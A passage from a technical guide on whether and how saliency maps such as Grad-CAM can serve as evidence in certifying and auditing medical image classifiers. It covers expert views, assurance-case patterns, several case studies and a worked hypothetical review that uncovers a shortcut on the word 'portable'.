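Many of the experts were sceptical about showing explanations to users to build trust. A user who does not understand the classifier may not understand the explanation method either, and two methods can give different explanations for the same prediction. One expert suggested training users in both the classifier and the explanation method. Some said that doctors need explanations only in particular cases, while researchers tend to assume that every prediction should come with one.

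The experts were divided over certification. Some expected explanations to have little influence, because regulators can set performance thresholds instead and because explanations of complex systems are not robust or complete enough. Almost all the experts thought that explainability cannot truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. This is a serious problem for a certifier who has to decide whether an explanation is good enough for its reader, but less serious for the narrower question of whether a saliency map reflects the model, which randomization and deletion tests can partly answer.

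Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers check whether the manufacturer's evidence meets the standard's requirements but have no process for checking that the evidence is correct. A manufacturer can submit a misleading saliency map in good faith, for example by using Grad-CAM on a network with several fully connected layers. A certifier who only confirmed that the file contained explanations would accept it.

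Fresz and colleagues say either the manufacturer must guarantee that the explanations are correct or the certifier must examine how the manufacturer produced them. They consider such a guarantee hardly possible with current methods. Examining the process is more realistic, but it requires certifiers with considerable expertise in AI and explanation methods.

Another expert questioned the assumption, behind much software testing, that a program treats similar inputs alike, so one test case can represent a whole group. It is hard to know which inputs a neural network treats alike. Anyone who generalizes from forty saliency maps makes the same assumption, but two radiographs may look equivalent to a radiologist when only one contains the tag that the network uses.

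The interviews are better evidence of which arguments exist than of how many certifiers hold them. The researchers recruited the experts from their own networks, and all the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers argue that more interviews with similarly informed people would have added little, but people from other countries or industries might have disagreed with the experts.

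*Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a 2021 white paper by the DEEL certification workgroup, also noted a lack of methods for proving that an explanation is correct. Proofs exist for some narrow properties, such as the completeness of Integrated Gradients and HiResCAM's guarantee, but none shows which pixels a network relied on.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a white paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), questions whether assessors and consumer protection bodies can use after-the-fact explanations securely and reliably. It acknowledges that these explanations help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models. All the saliency maps discussed here are after-the-fact explanations, because they are computed for a model that has already been trained. BSI wrote the paper partly for experts on the committees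 that are putting the AI Act into practice, so its doubts could influence future standards.

### The case for using explanations in certification

The second group in the interviews, which included many who had used explanation methods successfully, thought these methods should be part of certification. Certification is supposed to prevent harmful defects, and explanations have revealed defects early in development, so they can serve that purpose even if nobody can quantify how explainable a model is. These experts saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, and thought human inspectors would remain essential.

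This argument is strongest where other tests have gaps. If a model relies on a shortcut that works at every test hospital, such as a tag in the image, its test accuracy does not drop, but a reviewer might see the tag highlighted in a saliency map. ISO 21448 and EASA's guidance both allow this sort of check.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. If a map highlights a tag, the real evidence comes from painting out the tag and testing whether the model's output changes, so it hardly matters whether the map was faithful. If no map highlights anything suspicious, that result is only as good as the search. A certifier can reasonably give credit for a search with a known chance of finding a shortcut, but not for a set of maps that merely look reassuring.

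One expert expected certification itself to change. Regulators might ask whether using an AI system would lead to fewer injuries overall, instead of requiring it to stay below a fixed threshold of risk. They would then rely mainly on data about outcomes. Explanations could still help show why a system had failed and whether the same failure might happen elsewhere.

### When the supplier provides the maps

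A developer looking for faults in its own model has good reason to want accurate explanations, but a supplier seeking approval benefits from reassuring ones. The supplier can make its model's explanations misleading, and an auditor who sees only the finished maps may be unable to tell. The supplier's incentive to mislead grows as certifiers give explanations more weight.

Biased selection in good faith is probably more common than dishonesty. An engineer who believes in a classifier may assume that a map highlighting the shoulder is a glitch, discard it, and keep the one that highlights the lung. After enough such choices, the remaining maps reflect the engineer's expectations more than the model's behaviour.

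The auditor should therefore generate the maps or appoint someone independent to do it. The supplier can still propose the method and settings before the auditor chooses the images. Tests that add or remove a suspected feature are useful because they rely on the model's predictions rather than its explanations.

All of this depends on access. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system will have to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt. This duty is among the postponed requirements, and it is owed to the provider, not to the hospital or its auditor.

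A hospital should therefore use the purchase contract to secure what the auditor needs: the deployed model, the version used to compute gradients, the preprocessing code, and permission to run the auditor's own images. If the supplier refuses to share the weights, the auditor can still test the model by editing images and recording the predictions. The auditor can then use the supplier's maps to decide what to test, but should not accept them as evidence of how the model works.

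## Writing saliency maps into an assurance case

Suppliers often submit saliency maps without the argument that should connect them to a claim. An argument pattern can help by providing a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Researchers at the University of York have published one for interpretability and a larger set, AMLAS, for learned components in general.

### The York pattern for interpretability

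Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, start from the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer fills in which model this is, what kind of interpretability it needs, and the setting, time and audience. Three narrower claims support the main one:

- The method is right, meaning that it gives the promised kind of explanation and is faithful enough to the model.
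- The context is right, meaning that the explanation reaches the people who need it, when and where they need it.
- The format is right, meaning that those people can understand it.

A heatmap on a radiologist's screen may easily support the claim about context, but the claim about method is harder to support. A saliency map explains a single prediction, so it is the wrong kind of explanation if the developer has promised to explain the whole model. Its faithfulness also needs separate tests. Ward and Habli cite work in which even high-fidelity explanations could mislead people, and they leave developers to decide how faithful an explanation must be in a given context.

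Their worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease with two networks. The first turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and the second uses this map to produce a diagnosis. Clinicians can look at the tissue map to see what the second network received. By contrast, a classifier computes its score without using the Grad-CAM map, so the developer has to show that the map corresponds to the classifier's computation. The tissue map still doesn't explain how either network reached its output.

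A developer could support every claim in this pattern and still have an unsafe classifier, because the main claim is only that people can interpret the model. The assurance case also has to connect interpretability to a hazard.

### Where AMLAS places the evidence

AMLAS makes this connection by starting from the hazards of the whole system. Its six stages define the component's role, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and then cover data, training, verification and deployment. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

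Every AMLAS case must include requirements for performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues allow interpretability as a further safety requirement only if the developer clearly links it to a safety outcome. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) still treat performance and robustness as the minimum in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The English National Health Service's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends considering interpretability and explainability case by case. It also recommends involving clinicians early, because the terms mean different things to different users.

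For a chest radiograph classifier, where the maps belong depends on their purpose:

- If radiologists will use maps to decide when to overrule the classifier, the maps fall under an interpretability requirement. The hazard is a wrong prediction that nobody catches, so the developer needs evidence that radiologists catch more errors with the maps.
- If the concern is a hospital tag, the requirement is better treated as one of robustness, for example that predictions should not change when someone removes the tag. Edited images can verify this without any maps.
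- If developers used maps to search for shortcuts that nobody had listed, the maps support the claim that the robustness tests cover the right features.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts evaluate the explanations as part of verification. In the retinal example, developers could show clinicians the tissue maps without the diagnoses to check that the maps are understandable. The same exercise with heatmaps would test whether clinicians can understand the format, but not whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model.

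AMLAS also requires verification to be independent of development. Paterson and colleagues want testers to gather verification data with an adversarial mindset and include many realistic cases likely to cause problems, which is the opposite of what a supplier does by picking the clearest maps.

### The ventilator case

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents a partial safety argument for a network that predicts when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to reinsert it urgently, while leaving it in too long prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The network used 25 items of patient data, such as heart rate and sedation level, rather than images, so the argument applies to saliency maps only by analogy.

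The researchers chose a convolutional network because its AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for the next best model, logistic regression, which is easier to interpret. They then used three kinds of explanation to support different claims.

| Claim | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training reflected the safety requirement | The training examples that most influenced one prediction | Patients who had needed the tube reinserted tended to make the prediction worse, so the researchers excluded them |
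| Predictions rest on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT, which scores each input's importance, averaged over the dataset | Sedation level and inspired oxygen ranked highest, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals, which are changes to the inputs that reverse a prediction | In the examples for one patient, at least five inputs had to change |

For both DeepLIFT and the counterfactuals, the argument separates the claim that the method was a reasonable choice from the claim about what it found. The same structure would suit saliency maps, because a reviewer could challenge the method separately from the picture. However, the researchers justify DeepLIFT with general reasons, such as its ability to handle plateaus in the output, rather than with a test of its faithfulness to this network. DeepLIFT's ranking of the inputs is plausible because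 it agrees with clinical knowledge, but an average over the dataset can hide an input that matters for only a few patients.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient cannot establish robustness and mark that claim as unfinished. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety, and that developers will often still need clinical trials.

They also note that importance scores are limited for images, because highlighted regions may not correspond to concepts people recognize. A doctor can judge whether sedation level is a sensible reason for a prediction, but a bright patch over the left lung is harder to judge because the network could be responding to cloudy tissue, the edge of a rib or a tube.

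### An automated test for an underpass camera

*Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues, 2021) studies a small network that classified images from a fixed camera in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. The classes were pedestrian, dog walker, bicyclist and empty. The researchers claim that Grad-CAM maps can help developers demonstrate five of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI set by an EU expert group, and that software could analyse the maps to detect biased models.

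The network was 80 per cent accurate on 110 daytime test images. As evidence for their claims, the researchers present a selection of maps and one map averaged over the test set. The most informative map came from a separate night-time image, in which the network misclassified a pedestrian as a bicyclist with 93 per cent confidence. The map highlighted the curb, and the researchers then found that several training images of bicyclists showed a dark puddle along the curb. They suggest that the network had learned to associate the puddle with bicyclists and mistook the night-time shadows for water.

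This explanation is reasonable, but the paper does not test it. The researchers could have painted out the puddle in some images, added it to others and recorded whether the predictions changed.

The averaged map was also bright in the top right corner and high on the left wall, although the researchers found nothing in those parts of the training images that should have mattered. They interpret this as another sign of bias in the data. It could also be a fault in the maps, like the patch that hardly moved in the maps of the wafer-inspection networks. A map of a blank image or a randomization test might have helped tell the two apart.

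In the automated test, a person would draw a box around the object in each test image, and the image would fail if the map's highlight lay outside the box. The researchers give an example in which the network correctly identified a pedestrian with 98.9 per cent confidence, but the highlight missed the person. They propose the test as future work, so they do not report how often it would catch a biased model or reject a sound one.

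Both kinds of mistake are likely, because the test measures plausibility. A network that relied on the puddle would pass whenever the puddle lay inside the bicyclist's box. A sound network could fail because Grad-CAM misplaced the highlight, which can happen if this cut-down VGG-16 kept several fully connected layers. Developers could still use the test to choose images for closer inspection.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was very small and that moving from a fixed camera to one on a vehicle would be a big step. Their results still support the narrower claim that Grad-CAM maps led developers to a possible flaw in the training data.

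### The turtle detector

Deeper Insights' *Enhancing AI Explainability in Turtle Detection using Grad-CAM* is a case study in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques. The developers built a model to distinguish turtles from debris and other sea life, and added Grad-CAM because they did not fully understand the model's performance. They claim the maps ensured people could easily interpret the model's decisions and built confidence in its reliability. They also say the maps revealed artefacts behind some wrong predictions, which helped improve the model's accuracy further.

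The text provides almost no evidence for these claims. It does not name the artefacts, describe a test set or give the accuracy before and after the improvements. It reports no test of whether the maps were faithful or anyone interpreted them correctly. Deeper Insights concedes that Grad-CAM may be too general for diagnosing specific problems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it helped to find the artefacts.

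The case study's account of finding faults with Grad-CAM is believable, since saliency maps have exposed shortcuts elsewhere. But confidence in the detector's reliability should come from its error rates, especially for partly hidden turtles. The case study illustrates how a team might use Grad-CAM, but another developer could not cite it as evidence that the technique works.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases did not specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was, or how much it covered. A reviewer has to ask the same questions about saliency maps.

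### A hypothetical review of fifty maps

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a supplier offers a hospital a classifier that flags pneumonia on chest radiographs. In the assurance case, the supplier claims that "the model looks at the lungs" and includes 50 Grad-CAM++ maps, each brightest over a lung.

The reviewer first asks how the supplier selected the images. An engineer had generated maps for 400 pneumonia cases that the classifier got right and picked the 50 clearest. The folder therefore leaves out the other 350 maps and every wrong prediction. The reviewer replaces it with 300 radiographs chosen at random from the hospital's own films that the classifier labels as pneumonia. If a shortcut appears in 1 per cent of those films, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

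The supplier's records of the settings don't identify the layer, and the software scaled each map to its own maximum. Before drawing any new maps, the reviewer fixes the layer, the target class and a shared colour scale, and arranges to keep the raw values.

The 50 maps also came from the wrong version of the model, 2.1. The hospital will receive version 2.3, which the supplier has retrained on radiographs from two more hospitals. Jia and colleagues recommend regenerating explanations whenever a model changes, and the reviewer takes all the new maps from version 2.3.

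Next, the reviewer checks the architecture. The classifier is a DenseNet-121, so the values in each signed Grad-CAM map from the layer that feeds the pooling should add up to the class score, apart from the bias. The reviewer draws these maps instead of Grad-CAM++ maps and confirms that the sums match the scores. With a VGG-16, the reviewer could not have made this check, and the claim would have depended much more on tests that cover parts of the image.

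The supplier has not tested the maps, so the reviewer does. The maps change as they should when the weights, the class or the image changes. The reviewer then covers the highlighted region in each of the 300 radiographs and compares the effect with that of covering each of 20 other regions of the same size. Covering the highlighted region lowers the pneumonia score the most in 246 radiographs (82 per cent). If the highlighted regions were no more important than the others, this would happen in only about 14. The maps therefore usually identify a region that the model used, but not reliably enough for anyone to assume this about a particular radiograph.

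The last question is whether the maps chosen for the assurance case represent the full set. Most of the 300 maps highlight a lung, but 12 highlight the word "portable", which staff add to films taken at the bedside. Very ill patients are more likely to have bedside X-rays, so the word could help to predict pneumonia. A random sample of 50 maps would have had a 13 per cent chance of including none of these 12, and an engineer choosing the clearest lung maps would almost certainly have left them out.

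The reviewer then collects 60 films that contain the word and that the classifier labels as pneumonia. Painting out the word reverses 21 of these predictions, while painting out a patch of the same size in the opposite corner reverses only one, which indicates that the classifier relies on the word as a shortcut.

### Rewriting the supplier's claim

"The model looks at the lungs" is too vague to test, because it could mean that the model used the lungs in these 50 images, that it uses nothing else, or that users can trust its predictions. The original folder supports only this statement:

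- "For version 2.1, Grad-CAM++ maps were brightest over a lung in 50 correctly classified pneumonia cases that the supplier selected."

This is true but of little use in an assurance case, because it would be equally true of a classifier that relied on the word "portable" in other images. The review supports two more useful statements:

- "For version 2.3, covering the region that Grad-CAM highlighted lowered the pneumonia score more than covering any of 20 comparison regions in 246 of 300 radiographs, chosen at random from those that the classifier labelled as pneumonia at this hospital."
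- "Removing the word 'portable' reversed 21 of 60 pneumonia predictions."

Both statements concern only radiographs that the classifier labelled as pneumonia. The reviewer would need another sample to find out why it misses cases.

The supplier might respond by restricting the classifier to films without the word. Lee and colleagues call the resulting claim a constrained claim, because it asserts safety only within stated limits. But a network that learned to rely on the word may miss pneumonia when the word is absent, so the hospital should ask for the detection rate on unmarked films before accepting the restriction.

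Retraining the network on images without the word would be more thorough, but it would produce a new version, and the reviewer would have to repeat the tests. An assurance case should list the changes that would make its evidence out of date, such as retraining or a move to another hospital. At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

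The case should also set its pass marks in advance. If the supplier and hospital had agreed that removing a marking could reverse at most 1 per cent of predictions, nobody could have argued afterwards that 21 reversals out of 60 was acceptable.

### Evidence beyond the maps

Some safety problems need evidence other than saliency maps. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came from a patient group that was 93.6 per cent male. Explanations of individual predictions could all look sensible even if the model performed worse for women, but separate error rates for men and women would show the difference. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that verification data can come from different hospitals than the development data, which makes the test more independent.

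The table gives the minimum tests for each of the three audit claims, along with wording that the results could support. The letters stand for details the supplier must fill in.

| Audit claim | Tests required | Wording permitted | Stronger evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used a certain region | Weight, class and image tests on the deployed version, and covering the highlighted region and comparison regions | "In version V, covering the highlighted region lowered the score more than covering any comparison region in X of N randomly chosen images" | Edited images in which only the suspected evidence changes, and the same tests at other hospitals |
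| The model does not rely on a shortcut | Adding and removing each suspected feature, and a search of randomly chosen maps with a measured detection rate | "In version V, adding or removing feature F changed X of N predictions, and a search of M maps found no other suspected shortcut" | External validation at hospitals that supplied no training data, and error rates with and without the feature and by sex, age and scanner |
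| A user can trust a particular prediction | For a monitor, a comparison with the classifier's confidence on labelled local cases. For human readers, a comparison of decisions with and without maps, including cases where the classifier is wrong | "On N labelled cases at hospital H, adding map property P to confidence raised the AUC for detecting errors by X", or "Readers corrected X per cent of wrong predictions with maps and Y per cent without them" | Error rates for each finding and patient group at the hospital where staff will use the classifier, and a clinical trial |
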